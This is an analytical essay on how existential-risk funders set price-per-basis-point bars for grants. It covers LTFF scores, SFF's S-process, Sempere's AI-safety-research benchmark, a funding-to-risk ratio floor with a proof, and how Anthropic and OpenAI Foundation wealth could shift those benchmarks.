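Someone could still apply this bar to existential risk. At $50 per healthy year, a one-basis-point reduction in risk that saves 40 healthy years for each of 800,000 people is worth $1.6 billion. But this is a break-even price, and Coefficient Giving could spend all its money for catastrophic risks on projects that cost much less per basis point.

### How existential-risk funders choose

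Coefficient Giving gives no bar and no price per basis point in its description of the Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities fund.

The Long-Term Future Fund publishes its bar as a score. One fund manager investigates each application and rates it from −5 to +5, and other managers may add their own ratings. The fund approves the grant if the average is above its threshold. According to the fund's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* (August 2023), the threshold was then 2.9, after varying between 2.0 and 2.5 in the past. Donations were unusually low and applications had become better and more numerous, and either change would have raised the bar.

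To show donors what extra money would buy, the fund ranked six months of applications by score, added up their costs from the highest score down, and described fictional grants based on the real ones at each level.

| Money for six months | Score needed | A grant that would newly qualify |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | above 2.9 | A year's stipend for a machine-learning researcher to study how language models work internally, $120,000 |
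| $5 million | about 2.5 | Translation of a series of essays into Spanish, $15,000 |
| $7.5 million | about 2.0 | Communications training for people at organisations concerned with the long-term future, $58,000 |
| $10 million | below 2.0 | A student's trip to present a paper that the managers do not consider especially valuable, $2,000 |

The quality of the marginal grant falls as the budget grows, as it does with the five invented projects. But the fund warns that its scores are imprecise except near the threshold, because managers mainly try to judge whether an application belongs above or below it and don't try to track expected cost-effectiveness. A grant that scores 4 is not necessarily twice as good as one that scores 2, and nobody can convert the move from 2.5 to 2.9 into dollars per basis point.

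The threshold also depends on how long the fund is prepared to hold its money. The Long-Term Future Fund evens out its spending over months but generally doesn't save from one year to the next. After a windfall it would look for more applications and lower its bar, so it might fund a project one year that it would reject in another. The fund says it will reject projects it expects to do net harm, however much it raises. The Long-Term Future Fund's *The Grant Decision Boundary* (November 2024) again gave fictionalised examples near the threshold, and told donors that more money would pay for projects of similar or slightly lower quality.

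The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) asks its evaluators, whom it calls recommenders, for more detailed numbers. *SFF’s “S-process” for making grant recommendations* describes software that lets the funder and the evaluators simulate different ways of dividing the money. Each evaluator states how much good the next dollar would do at every level of funding for each applicant. The funder, Jaan Tallinn, similarly states how much he wants to rely on each evaluator, and he has the final say.

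Suppose an evaluator thinks that the first dollar given to organisation X is worth 10 units, and that the value of each further dollar falls steadily, reaching zero at $400,000. The first dollar given to organisation Y is worth 6 units, and the value of further dollars falls steadily to zero at $1 million. The first $160,000 should go to X, because until then X's next dollar is worth more than 6 units. After that, the evaluator does the most good by dividing the money so that the next dollar is worth the same at both organisations. With a total of $780,000, X receives $280,000 and Y receives $500,000, and the next dollar to either is worth 3 units. With $1.09 million, they receive $340,000 and $750,000, and the next dollar is worth 1.5 units.

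Those values of 3 units and 1.5 units are the evaluator's bars at the two budgets. The units have no meaning outside the calculation, since doubling every number would leave the grants unchanged. An evaluator may think in basis points, but the procedure works equally well without them.

In an earlier round, the software let the simulated evaluators take turns, each giving $1,000 at a time to the organisation whose next dollar they valued most. An organisation could receive money because one evaluator was enthusiastic, even if the others were not. In the 2025 round, twelve evaluators worked in three groups, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). They recommended about $1.6 million for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI risk, and all but $46,000 of it came from one group of three people. The software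 also simulated an average evaluator, which weighted everyone's opinions equally and gave the institute nothing. In its general advice to applicants, the fund says that the outcome of a round varies with who the reviewers are.

The round distributed about $35 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) reports simulations of how the fund would have distributed another $5 million or $15 million. METR, which tests what AI systems can do, would have received $220,000 from the smaller increase and $1.21 million from the larger one. Whistleblower Netzwerk, a German charity that hosts a project called OAISIS, would have received nothing from the smaller increase and $300,000 from the larger one. The simulations show the effect of lowering the bar for real organisations, as the earlier example did for projects A to E.

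For 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund planned separate rounds for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, each with its own evaluators and a budget of $2 million to $4 million. With separate budgets, the last dollar can do more good in one round than in another, which Coefficient Giving's single bar is meant to prevent. The fund accepts this because it wants to support kinds of work that its earlier rounds may have missed.

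### Judgement, rubrics and relative values

Both the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund start from expert judgement and turn it into numbers. Sempere accepts expert judgement in moderation. It is quick and can work if the experts are good, but they don't write down their bar, so an outsider can't check whether two grants met the same one.

A scoring rubric makes the judgement easier to inspect. The evaluator rates each project on several criteria and adds up the points, as Animal Charity Evaluators and Charity Entrepreneurship have done for other causes. Sempere advises against this because twice as many points doesn't mean twice as much value. The factors behind a project's effect usually multiply rather than add. Suppose one project scores 5 for the importance of its problem and 0 for its chance of success, while another scores 2 on both. The first gets the higher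 total, 5 points to 4, even though it has no chance of success.

Evaluators can avoid this by comparing projects directly. Several people estimate how many times as valuable one project is as another, and a researcher uses their answers to place all the projects on a single scale. The answers are rarely fully consistent. Someone might say that A is worth 3 times as much as B, B is worth 5 times as much as C, and A is worth 8 times as much as C, although the first two answers imply that A is worth 15 times as much as C. Lowering the first two answers and raising the third by the same factor makes them consistent and puts A at about 10 times C. The exercise exposes such contradictions, but it takes a lot of time, and it doesn't record the reasons for the ratios unless the participants also write them down. The scale gives only relative values, so to turn it into prices, someone has to estimate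 how many basis points of risk at least one of the projects removes.

Sempere is more favourable to estimating intermediate outputs, such as research papers, policy meetings or people mentored, and adjusting for their quality. These outputs are easier to observe than existential risk. A fellowship could compare the later careers of applicants it narrowly accepted and narrowly rejected, who should otherwise be similar, and combine several years of applicants for a larger sample. But a funder choosing between 20 good papers and 10 well-trained researchers still needs to know how many papers a researcher is worth, which requires either relative values or a direct estimate of risk.

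A reference project simplifies that choice. The funder picks one existing project that can absorb more money and asks whether each proposal does more good per dollar. Open Philanthropy used cash transfers this way in 2015. Sometimes the answer is clear without estimating how much good either project does, for example when two organisations plan the same work and one has a better team at half the cost. When the projects differ in kind, the funder has to estimate the good each does in the same unit.

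### Using another fund as the reference

An existing fund is an obvious benchmark for a small donor, who can always give to it. A proposal that does less good per dollar than the fund's next grant therefore isn't worth supporting. The Long-Term Future Fund encouraged this comparison by telling donors to give elsewhere if they believed another organisation could use their money better. It also published examples of its marginal grants, which most funders don't do.

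Sempere decided against using the Long-Term Future Fund as a benchmark, partly because its returns fall steeply as it spends more, so the benchmark would keep changing. The fund's own report that its threshold rose from 2.0 to 2.9 in less than a year supports this. Sempere also believes that the fund spends only about an hour on each grant, so an organisation with more time should be able to find better ones. He adds that his own research left him unimpressed by the fund's record, but that research is unpublished, so nobody else can check it.

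His objection that the fund's value varies by year is weaker. He supposes that its grants could turn out to be worth 0.1 in one year and 10 in another, in arbitrary units. If that difference comes from luck, a donor can still use the expected value for both years, because they have to decide before the results are known. The objection matters if the quality of the fund's decisions also changes, because a donor would then have to reassess the fund every year.

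Funders who use one another as references can also wait for each other to act. Suppose two funders can each afford one project. Both like A best, but the first prefers B to C and the second prefers C to B. If the first funder pays for A, the second will pay for C. If the first waits until the second has paid for A, it can pay for B, which it prefers to C. The second has the same reason to wait, and A may get nothing while they do. Deference can also make a project look bad without any evidence against it, because each funder takes the other's silence as a sign that the other has found a flaw. Sempere has the impression that this sometimes happens among start-up investors.

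### Technical AI safety research as the reference

Because the Long-Term Future Fund spent so much on technical AI safety research, Sempere thought it simpler to use that research as the reference, specifically the kind done through MATS, a programme that selects and mentors people who want to make AI systems safer. Funders should then prefer this research to any proposal that removes less risk per dollar. Sempere suggests the comparison despite his doubts about how much money already goes to such work. He combines it with two price limits, a much stricter one for projects to fund enthusiastically and a much laxer one for projects to reject outright.

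Estimating the effect of one researcher would mean multiplying several small and unfamiliar probabilities, starting with the chance that their approach is even correct. Sempere starts with the whole field instead, because he finds it easier to form an intuition about a larger effect. He divides the cost of the field so far by the risk it has removed:

price per basis point = (people × yearly cost per person × years worked) / basis points removed

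His inputs are wide ranges:

| Input | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Existential risk removed | 0.01% (1 basis point) | 2% (200 basis points) |
| People in the field | 300 | 10,000 |
| Cost per person per year | $70,000 | $150,000 |
| Average career so far | 3 years | 7 years |

If 1,700 people each worked for 4.5 years at $100,000 a year, the field would have cost about $765 million. If it removed 30 basis points of existential risk, it would have spent $25.5 million per basis point. Sempere's simulation repeatedly draws the inputs at random. Its median is $26.7 million per basis point, and most results lie between $1.8 million and $1.25 billion.

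The median is about a quarter of the $100 million per basis point that Zhang was comfortable with. A proposal at $60 million per basis point would meet Zhang's bar but be a worse purchase than more AI safety research, if the estimate is right and the research can absorb the money.

The formula gives an average price for everything the field has done, but a funder needs to know the price of adding the next researcher. Sempere argues that MATS is probably at least as cost-effective as the field's average, because it selects carefully and its participants include some of the outstanding people who may account for most of the field's effect. This is plausible if MATS expands modestly, but less convincing if it expands a lot, because it would then have to admit weaker applicants and find many more mentors. Sempere doesn't claim that his reference can grow as easily as cash transfers, and he notes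 that if a new billionaire paid for all the plausible research, the benchmark would need to be revised or discarded.

### Why the mean price is $94 billion

The simulation gives cost-effectiveness both as a price per basis point of risk removed and as basis points removed per million dollars. The medians of the two measures are consistent, but the means differ greatly.

| Measure | Mean | Median |
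|---|---|---|
| Price per basis point | about $94 billion | $26.7 million |
| Basis points removed per $1 million | 0.136 | 0.0374 |
| The row above, converted to a price | about $7.4 million | about $26.7 million |

Suppose a programme costs $100 million and has an even chance of removing either 10 basis points of risk or 0.01. It removes about 5 basis points on average, so the funder pays about $20 million per expected basis point. Funding 100 independent programmes like this would cost $10 billion and remove about 500 basis points in expectation, which is the same rate. The price per basis point for a single programme, however, will be either $10 million or $10 billion, and the mean of those prices is just over $5 billion. That mean gives enormous weight to the failures, although a failed programme can't lose more than the $100 million it cost.

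The $94 billion figure isn't even stable. Sempere says he often uses a lognormal distribution for quantities without an upper limit and a beta distribution for probabilities. Fitting these to his four ranges, treated as 90% intervals, reproduces the mean of 0.136. But the fitted distribution puts so much probability on reductions very close to zero that the mean price is infinite. A simulation with a limited number of draws still gives a finite answer, but that answer depends mostly on the few draws closest to zero, so another run could produce a very different number.

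A funder who wants to remove as much risk as possible on average should use the mean number of basis points per dollar, which gives a cost of about $7.4 million per basis point for the reference project. Suppose a proposal is expected to remove one basis point for every $10 million. It looks better than the reference project if compared with that project's median of $26.7 million, but the reference project would remove more risk on average for the same money. The funder should summarise both projects in the same way, since comparing one's median with the other's mean can reverse the ranking.

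The $7.4 million figure also has a weakness, because its calculation treats the size of the field and the risk it has removed as unrelated. Some draws therefore combine a few hundred people with a reduction of nearly 2 percentage points, which raises the mean reduction per dollar considerably. But a definition of the field broad enough to count 10,000 people would also count more work. If a field twice as large removed twice as much risk, the right figure would be the average cost divided by the average reduction, which is about $26 million on the same fitted distributions. The funder should still use an expected reduction per dollar, but the inputs aren't enough to determine whether that means $7 million or $26 million.

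### SoGive's doubts and the possibility of harm

SoGive added a note questioning all four inputs to the estimate. It suspects that the field may have removed more risk than Sempere assumes, that the field may be smaller, and that the average career so far may be much shorter, each of which would lower the price. It also suspects that each person may cost more, which would raise it. For the size of the field, Sempere cites a 2022 estimate by 80,000 Hours of 100 to 800 full-time workers, but he uses a higher range because the field has grown and some relevant research goes by other names. Using the 2022 figures and leaving everything else unchanged would reduce the median price to about a sixth, between $4 million and $5 million.

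The least certain input is the risk removed. Sempere bases his range on his view that the reduction isn't completely insignificant but is definitely below 5%, with 2% as a reasonable upper limit. The price changes in inverse proportion to this estimate, so someone who thinks the field has removed ten times as much risk will get a price ten times lower, and no record of results can settle the disagreement.

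The range also leaves out the possibility that the field has increased the risk. Safety researchers' warnings that AI could become extremely powerful may have encouraged less scrupulous people to build it. Sempere points out that the rationality community, which overlaps with the AI safety field, was involved in the creation of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that their success attracted imitators. He models only the field's positive effects because he considers technical research relatively harmless.

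Including the harm could raise the price considerably. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the field has added as much risk as it would otherwise have removed. The expected reduction falls to 60% of the original (80% minus 20%), and a price of $7.4 million rises to about $12.3 million. If the chance of harm is 50%, the expected reduction is zero and the research can't serve as a benchmark.

A funder could limit its grants to work that seems unlikely to do damage, such as interpretability research, which studies how AI models work internally. Sempere concedes that this wouldn't prevent harm caused by drawing attention to AI. He also suggests that the attention may already have done all the damage it will do, in which case new research could be beneficial even if the field's past effect was not. But the field's record would then be a poor guide to the effect of additional funding, and the price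 calculated from that record would be much less useful as a benchmark.

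## Dividing total funding by total risk

A funder can set a benchmark without estimating what any past project achieved. The calculation needs only two totals: *F*, all the money available for reducing existential risk, and *r*, all the existential risk, in basis points. Dividing the first by the second gives the funding-to-risk ratio, in dollars per basis point:

funding-to-risk ratio = *F*/*r*

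With $17 billion in funding and 1,700 basis points of risk, the ratio is $10 million per basis point. If removing each basis point cost that much, the money would run out just as the risk reached zero. If each cost $20 million to remove, funders would run out of money with half the risk remaining. If each cost $5 million, they would eliminate the risk and have $8.5 billion left.

### The two published versions

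In the 2021 Effective Altruism Forum discussion, Zhang mentioned a friend who had divided all the movement's funds by the remaining existential risk. After adjusting for marginal projects being worse than average ones, the friend got numbers similar to Zhang's or slightly smaller.

Zhang didn't report the friend's inputs, but other figures from the time allow a rough estimate. A participant in the discussion thought the movement might have $50 billion. Dividing that by Ord's one in six gives $30 million per basis point. The friend would have had to multiply this by a little more than three to reach $100 million, the bottom of Zhang's range. The same participant noted that estimates of the movement's money had been as low as $8 billion before Ben Todd updated them that year, which would give only $4.8 million per basis point. Both totals include money for global health and animal welfare,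 so they overstate *F*.

Sempere uses the ratio as the stricter of his two price limits. He estimates that $3 billion to $15 billion is available. The low end assumes that only part of Open Philanthropy's roughly $10 billion would go to existential risk, and the high end allows for other funders. He puts the risk at 7% to 30% over roughly the next hundred years, based on his own judgement.

Dividing the midpoints of these ranges, $9 billion and 1,850 basis points, gives $4.9 million per basis point. Sempere's simulation, which draws both inputs at random, has a mean of $5.4 million and a median of $4.2 million, with most results between $1.5 million and $13.2 million. The mean is higher than the median because some draws combine high funding with low risk.

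The simulation also gives a mean of 0.288 basis points per million dollars, or about $3.5 million per basis point. The two averages are much closer than those for AI safety research, because Sempere's range for total risk is well above zero.

### Why the ratio is a floor on the marginal price

Sempere justifies the limit by pointing out that it would be a good outcome if the existential-risk community spent all its money and brought the risk down to zero. But this doesn't explain why funders should accept a price of *F*/*r* when they might find a cheaper way to reduce risk.

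If funders could buy every basis point of risk reduction at half the ratio *F*/*r*, they would eliminate all the risk with half their money and have nothing to buy with the rest. Some of the budget must therefore go to projects that cost at least *F*/*r* per basis point, and if funders buy the cheapest reductions first, those projects come last.

A short proof makes this exact. It is original to this reference. Let *R*(*x*) be the number of basis points that funders remove by spending *x* dollars as well as they can. The proof needs three assumptions:

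- Spending nothing removes nothing, so *R*(0) = 0.
- Returns never increase, so each dollar removes at most as much risk as the dollar before it.
- Funders can't remove more risk than exists, so *R*(*F*) ≤ *r*.

The slope of *R* at *F*, written *R*′(*F*), is the risk that the last dollar removes. Since no earlier dollar removes less, the last dollar removes at most the average amount:

*R*′(*F*) ≤ *R*(*F*)/*F*

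By the third assumption, the average is at most *r*/*F*. Therefore:

*R*′(*F*) ≤ *r*/*F*

The marginal price is 1/*R*′(*F*), so it is at least *F*/*r*.

A project that truly costs less than *F*/*r* therefore removes more risk per dollar than the last project funded, so funders should fund it. A project that costs more than *F*/*r* may still deserve money, because *F*/*r* is only a lower bound on the marginal price, which can be far higher.

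In answer to Zhang's question, one respondent assumed that the movement had $50 billion and guessed how high existential risk over the next hundred years would be if the movement lost various parts of that sum. The guesses also imply how the risk would fall as the movement spent more.

| Money spent | Risk remaining | Price per basis point since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 17% | |
| $30 billion | 12% | $60 million |
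| $40 billion | 10.8% | about $83 million |
| $45 billion | 10.35% | about $111 million |
| $48 billion | 10.13% | about $136 million |
| $50 billion | 10% | about $154 million |

The respondent concluded that the movement should pay up to $154 million per basis point. On the same figures, the funding-to-risk ratio is $50 billion divided by 1,700 basis points, or about $29 million per basis point. A project at $100 million per basis point costs more than three times that ratio, but it still reduces risk more per dollar than the last $2 billion of spending.

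The marginal price in this example is more than five times the floor, for two reasons. The $50 billion removes only 700 of the 1,700 basis points, so the average price is about $71 million per basis point instead of $29 million. Returns also diminish, so the last basis points cost about twice the average. Zhang's friend adjusted for diminishing returns, but an estimate of the marginal price that starts from *F*/*r* must also allow for the risk that remains after the money is spent, or it will be too low.

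These numbers are one person's guesses, and they illustrate the proof without supporting its assumptions. Sempere says his limit would stop being useful if funders had enough money to eliminate all the risk with some left over, because they would then have no reason to hold out for a low price.

### Why more risk makes the benchmark stricter

The ratio rises with total funding and falls with total risk. If *F* doubles from $9 billion to $18 billion while the risk stays at 1,800 basis points, the ratio doubles from $5 million to $10 million per basis point. Funders can then accept higher prices because they can work further down the list of projects. If the risk doubles instead, the ratio halves to $2.5 million.

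It may seem backwards to demand cheaper projects in a more dangerous world. But when the risk is larger, the same project often removes more basis points. Suppose a project costs *c* dollars and removes a fraction *f* of the total risk, which is *f* × *r* basis points. Its price is *c*/(*f* × *r*), and it beats the benchmark if

*c*/(*f* × *r*) < *F*/*r*

Multiplying both sides by *r* and rearranging gives

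*c*/*F* < *f*

The total risk cancels out, so a project beats the benchmark if the share of the total risk it removes is larger than the share of the total funding it uses. With $9 billion available, a $90 million project uses 1% of the funding, so it has to remove more than 1% of the risk. That is 17 basis points on Ord's estimate and 25 on the median estimate from the 2026 Summit on Existential Security. Switching from Ord's estimate to the Summit's lowers the benchmark from about $5.3 million to $3.6 million per basis point, but the project's own cost per basis point falls in the same proportion if it removes the same fraction of the risk. Two people who disagree about the total risk will therefore reach the same verdict if they agree on that fraction.

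They can give different results for a project that removes a fixed number of basis points. Suppose new evidence doubles the estimated risk from AI and leaves the risk from asteroids unchanged. An asteroid project removes as much risk as before, but the benchmark is now stricter and the project may no longer meet it. This is reasonable if each dollar spent on AI work still removes the same fraction of AI risk, because it then removes twice as many basis points as before.

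Higher total risk doesn't reduce the value of removing one basis point of it either, or the price at which doing so breaks even with health charities. Someone who becomes more worried about existential risk has a reason to move money from other causes into reducing it, which would increase *F* and relax the benchmark again.

### How much money there is now

Sempere chose his funding range some years before 2026, and the owners and staff of AI companies have since become much richer. Several have promised large sums to charity, but only a small part of that money is for purposes that clearly include existential risk.

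Coefficient Giving has directed more than $8 billion since 2014, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. That total covers all its causes and counts money already granted, so it doesn't measure what remains. Sempere's estimate of about $10 billion may now be too low, because Moskovitz invested early in Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. In 2025 he and Tuna moved their stake to a nonprofit they have not publicly named.

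#### Anthropic's founders, staff and fund

Anthropic went public in November 2026 at $83 a share. Its seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, and KSL values this pledge at $112 billion. World Journal's *Anthropic上市 7名創辦人80%股權捐做慈善* reports that the founders hold 1.69 billion shares, which is consistent with KSL's figure, since 80% of those shares at $83 each would be worth about $112 billion. World Journal values the pledge at about $150 billion and the founders' total holdings at more than $180 billion, which implies a share price of about $107.

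The same shares can therefore add $112 billion or $150 billion to *F*, depending on the price. Canelakes (2026) points out in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that the value of all of Anthropic's planned giving depends on its share price. The founders can also withdraw their pledge, which Anthropic's listing documents describe as voluntary and revocable, and they haven't settled when they will give or to whom.

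Anthropic's staff have also pledged shares, and the company matches each one with three more for longer-serving employees and one more for newer employees. UA.News' *Anthropic's IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* reports TechCrunch's estimate that staff may have pledged about $23 billion and that the match could add about $53 billion. Anthropic has reserved more than 550 million shares for the match. About half of its employees take part, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to new 'public benefit' fund* (2026).

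Employees choose which causes to support. TechCrunch's interviews suggest that much of the money will go to AI safety research and to organisations associated with effective altruism, but those organisations also work on global health and animal welfare. The money may also take time to arrive, because many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Some may then put them into donor-advised funds, accounts from which donors can recommend grants years later.

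Anthropic has also put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund, worth about $80 billion at $95 a share. According to Sultan and Shah in *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund*, the fund could give to nonprofits, pay particular groups of people directly or help workers affected by AI. Its first announced commitment is $200 million to study AI's effects on workers. The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude* explains that Anthropic owns the fund as a company. Unlike a nonprofit foundation, the fund doesn't have to pay out a minimum share of its assets each year.

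#### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, held shares in the company worth about $130 billion in October 2025 (Taylor 2025, *Built to benefit everyone*). The foundation said it would first focus on a $25 billion commitment, divided between health research and "AI resilience", its term for technical work to increase AI's benefits and reduce its risks. It didn't say how much each would receive.

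Actual grants are much smaller so far. Zaremba reports in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants and expected to invest more than $1 billion across several programmes over the next year. The resilience programme covers engineered pandemics, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people. Work on pandemics and on keeping AI models under human control belongs in *F*. Some of the cybersecurity work may too, but research on how chatbots affect young people does not.

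| Source | Amount | How firm it is | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | about $10 billion, in Sempere's older estimate | Available for grants | Many causes, including existential risk |
| Anthropic's founders | $112 billion at $83 a share | Revocable pledge | Undecided |
| Anthropic's staff | about $23 billion | Pledged, depends on staff following through | Each employee's choice |
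| Anthropic's match | about $53 billion | Shares reserved, depends on staff gifts | Adds to staff gifts |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | about $80 billion at $95 a share | Company decides when to spend | Wider benefits of AI, including help for workers |
| OpenAI Foundation | about $130 billion in October 2025 | $25 billion committed | Health and AI resilience |

These sums add up to about $408 billion, but most of that will probably go to other causes. The next table shows how the ratio changes as more of the money counts towards *F*. The fractions are illustrative assumptions, since none of these donors has said how much will go to reducing existential risk. Each middle row adds to the row above it.

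| Money counted | *F* | Ratio at 1,700 basis points | Ratio at 2,500 basis points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint of Sempere's range | $9 billion | $5.3 million | $3.6 million |
| Plus half of the OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion | $21.5 billion | $12.6 million | $8.6 million |
| Plus a third of Anthropic's staff gifts and match | about $47 billion | about $28 million | about $19 million |
| Plus a third of the founders' pledge | about $84 billion | about $50 million | about $34 million |
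| Every sum in the previous table, in full | about $408 billion | about $240 million | about $163 million |

If total risk is 1,700 basis points, each additional $17 billion raises the floor by $10 million. The first two rows apply to a funder who counts only money with a stated purpose close to existential risk, and they put the floor between roughly $4 million and $13 million. That is still below the $26.7 million median for AI safety research, so the new wealth hasn't yet made this floor the more useful benchmark.

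The floor could rise above Zhang's $100 million per basis point if Anthropic's staff and founders give heavily to this cause, and in the last row it is well above that figure. If all that money went to existential risk and the proof's assumptions held, a bar of $100 million would be too strict, because funders would be rejecting projects cheaper than the ones they would eventually have to accept. But every donor in the table would then have to give nothing to health, poverty or displaced workers, and several have already said they will support such work.

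### The same ratio for all of humanity

Sempere uses the same ratio for his upper limit, above which funders should reject a project outright. Here *F* is the most that humanity could spend and *r* is a 100% risk, or 10,000 basis points.

Sempere starts with the kind of threat that people would find easiest to unite against, such as an asteroid heading for Earth. The world produces about $100 trillion a year, so ten years of its entire output would come to $1,000 trillion. He doesn't expect that degree of cooperation against AI, pandemics or nuclear war, where the danger is harder to verify. For these, he imagines a "mega Manhattan project" and assumes that it would reduce the risk from 100% to zero.

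| Input | Low | High | Middle value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | 10 million | 100 million | about 32 million |
| Yearly wage | $20,000 | $200,000 | about $63,000 |
| Years | 5 | 50 | about 16 |

The middle values are geometric means, which suit ranges that span a factor of ten. Their product is a cost of about $32 trillion. Dividing that by 10,000 basis points gives about $3.2 billion per basis point, the same as the median of Sempere's simulation. Most simulated results lie between $400 million and $23 billion.

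The middle estimate equals about 2% of the world's output each year for 16 years. Humanity could afford much more, so the limit depends mainly on Sempere's judgement of how well people would cooperate. Someone who expected a wartime effort would get a much higher figure.

Sempere rejects anything more expensive because it couldn't solve the problem even if all of humanity paid for it. If a method cost $6.4 billion per basis point, spending the whole $32 trillion on it would remove 5,000 of the 10,000 basis points and leave a 50% chance of catastrophe. He regards such a price as a warning sign that the method is grossly inefficient, or that the donor has let a tiny chance of an enormous benefit outweigh everything else.

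He doubts whether the limit strictly applies to small donors. A limit on what civilisation would pay need not hold for a small community, which might cooperate more closely or care much more about the distant future. He keeps the limit anyway, because he expects any reasonable project to be much cheaper and wants a quick way to discard the rest.

Diminishing returns provide a better argument for applying it to small donors. If the mega project really would eliminate the risk for $32 trillion, its average price would be $3.2 billion per basis point, and the first dollars would remove risk at that price or less. Donors with $9 billion have less than a thousandth of the project's budget, so they can still choose the cheapest ways to reduce risk and shouldn't need to pay more than the average. But if the project would leave much of the risk in place, its average price would be higher, and so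 would the limit for small donors.

The limit also depends on the assumption that existential catastrophe is certain without the spending. If humanity needed the same $32 trillion to eliminate Ord's 1,700 basis points of risk, the price would be nearly $19 billion per basis point. That is close to the $20 billion for Cotra's biosecurity programme, which Sempere's median limit would rule out. The higher figure matters little to a donor who counts only people now alive, because it is far above that donor's break-even price of about $4 billion.

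## What the funding-to-risk ratio assumes

Dividing $9 billion by Ord's 1,700 basis points gives a funding-to-risk ratio of $5.3 million per basis point. Anyone who uses that figure as the price of reducing risk makes seven assumptions, each at least partly false. If the true marginal price is higher than the ratio, the ratio is still a lower bound, but a funder who won't pay more than the ratio will turn down some good projects. If the true price is lower, the same funder may fund projects with money that better ones needed.

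| Assumption | If it is false, the true marginal price is |
|---|---|
| The marginal dollar does as much as the average dollar | usually higher |
| Returns never increase | possibly lower |
| Money can remove all the risk | higher |
| Philanthropic money is the only input | usually higher |
| Funders can set a stock of money against a century of risk | higher or lower |
| The risk estimate describes a world without the spending | possibly lower |
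| Reductions in separate risks add up | slightly lower |

### Average and marginal returns

The 2021 respondent who imagined the effective altruism movement losing its money estimated a marginal price of $154 million per basis point of existential risk for the last $2 billion. That is more than twice the average of $71 million for the whole $50 billion.

The respondent asked about a small loss because risk should change almost in proportion to money over so short a range, so the answer approximates what the last dollars achieve. But the method requires very fine judgement. If the respondent had put the risk after a $2 billion loss at 10.2% instead of 10.13%, the marginal price would have been $100 million per basis point instead of $154 million, and few people can tell those two probabilities apart by intuition. The respondent also suspected that most of what the movement was then funding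 cost less than $154 million per basis point, which is consistent because that price applies only to the last dollars of the $50 billion.

A 2023 model of the AI safety workforce has a much wider gap between average and marginal returns. It counts workers instead of dollars. It assumes that 350 people work in the field, that an ideal workforce of 100,000 would lower existential risk by 20 percentage points, and that returns are logarithmic, which means that each doubling of the workforce adds the same amount. A formula that fits these assumptions gives the reduction from *n* workers, in percentage points:

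*R*(*n*) = 20 × ln(*n* + 1)/ln(100,001)

Each doubling of the workforce removes about 1.2 percentage points of risk, whether the field grows from 350 people to 700 or from 35,000 to 70,000. The first 350 workers remove 10.2 points, an average of about 290 microdooms each. One more worker removes 49 microdooms, about a sixth of that average. This result depends heavily on the size of the current workforce. With 700 people already in the field, one more would remove only about 25 microdooms. The ideal workforce size matters less, since raising it from 100,000 to 10 million reduces what one more worker removes from 49 microdooms to 35.

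The same model can test the ratio, with workers in place of money. Dividing 350 workers by 2,000 basis points gives 0.175 workers per basis point, but removing the next basis point would take about two workers, more than 11 times as many. Most of this gap comes from diminishing returns, which multiply the number of workers needed per basis point by almost six. The rest arises because the 350 workers have removed only about half of the 2,000 basis points, which roughly doubles that number.

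A linear version of the model assumes that growing from 350 to 10,000 people would remove 10 percentage points of risk at a constant rate, or 10 microdooms per new worker. A logarithmic curve with the same total reduction over the same expansion would give 85 microdooms for the next worker. With diminishing returns, the next worker removes less risk than the average worker so far but more than the average future worker. Today's next dollar may likewise remove risk at a cost well below *F*/*r*, because *F* is money that funders have yet to spend. The floor applies to the last of those dollars, which should set the bar for funding.

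Logarithmic returns are a common assumption in this field. Owen Cotton-Barratt argued that the expected benefit of working on a problem of unknown difficulty should often grow roughly with the logarithm of the resources invested. Suppose a problem is equally likely to need between $1 million and $10 million, between $10 million and $100 million, or between $100 million and $1 billion. Raising the budget from $10 million to $100 million adds a one-in-three chance of solving it. Raising it from $100 million to $1 billion adds the same chance and costs ten times as much. *Pareto-Distributed Opportunities Imply Isoelastic Utility* notes that Open Philanthropy tends to treat returns to its grants as logarithmic by default, and suggests this may be mostly for convenience.

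For GiveWell, Open Philanthropy assumed in 2021 that returns diminish more slowly. In that model, each 1% increase in spending lowers the value of the next dollar by η = 0.375%. If the same rule holds from the first dollar to the last, then

marginal price = average price/(1 − η)

which makes the marginal price 1.6 times the average. The respondent's answers imply a multiple of 2.2, and the workforce model almost 6. Even if $9 billion could remove all 1,700 basis points, multiples of 1.6 to 6 would put the marginal price between about $8 million and $32 million. That leaves the ratio safe as a floor but makes it a poor estimate of what the next basis point will cost.

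### When returns increase

The floor depends on each dollar removing no more risk than the one before. *Existential risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions this. Money may achieve little until researchers have done enough good work to show how to use it, and the spending that gets the field past that threshold could be extremely valuable.

Suppose funders have $10 billion and face 1,000 basis points of risk, so the ratio is $10 million per basis point. The first $9 billion pays for research and laboratories and removes no risk. The last $1 billion pays for putting the results into use and removes 500 basis points. The marginal cost is then $2 million per basis point, a fifth of the ratio that was supposed to be its minimum.

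Now someone proposes an unrelated project that would remove 10 basis points for $80 million. At $8 million per basis point, it costs less than the ratio. But the $80 million has to come out of the last billion, where it would have removed 40 basis points, so funding the project leaves the world with 30 basis points more risk.

The usual advice for dividing money also fails here. *Concave and convex altruism* gives the rule of thumb for diminishing returns, which is to spend on the option with the best marginal return until another option's is higher. A funder who followed that rule would never start the $9 billion programme, because the first dollar spent on it has no effect.

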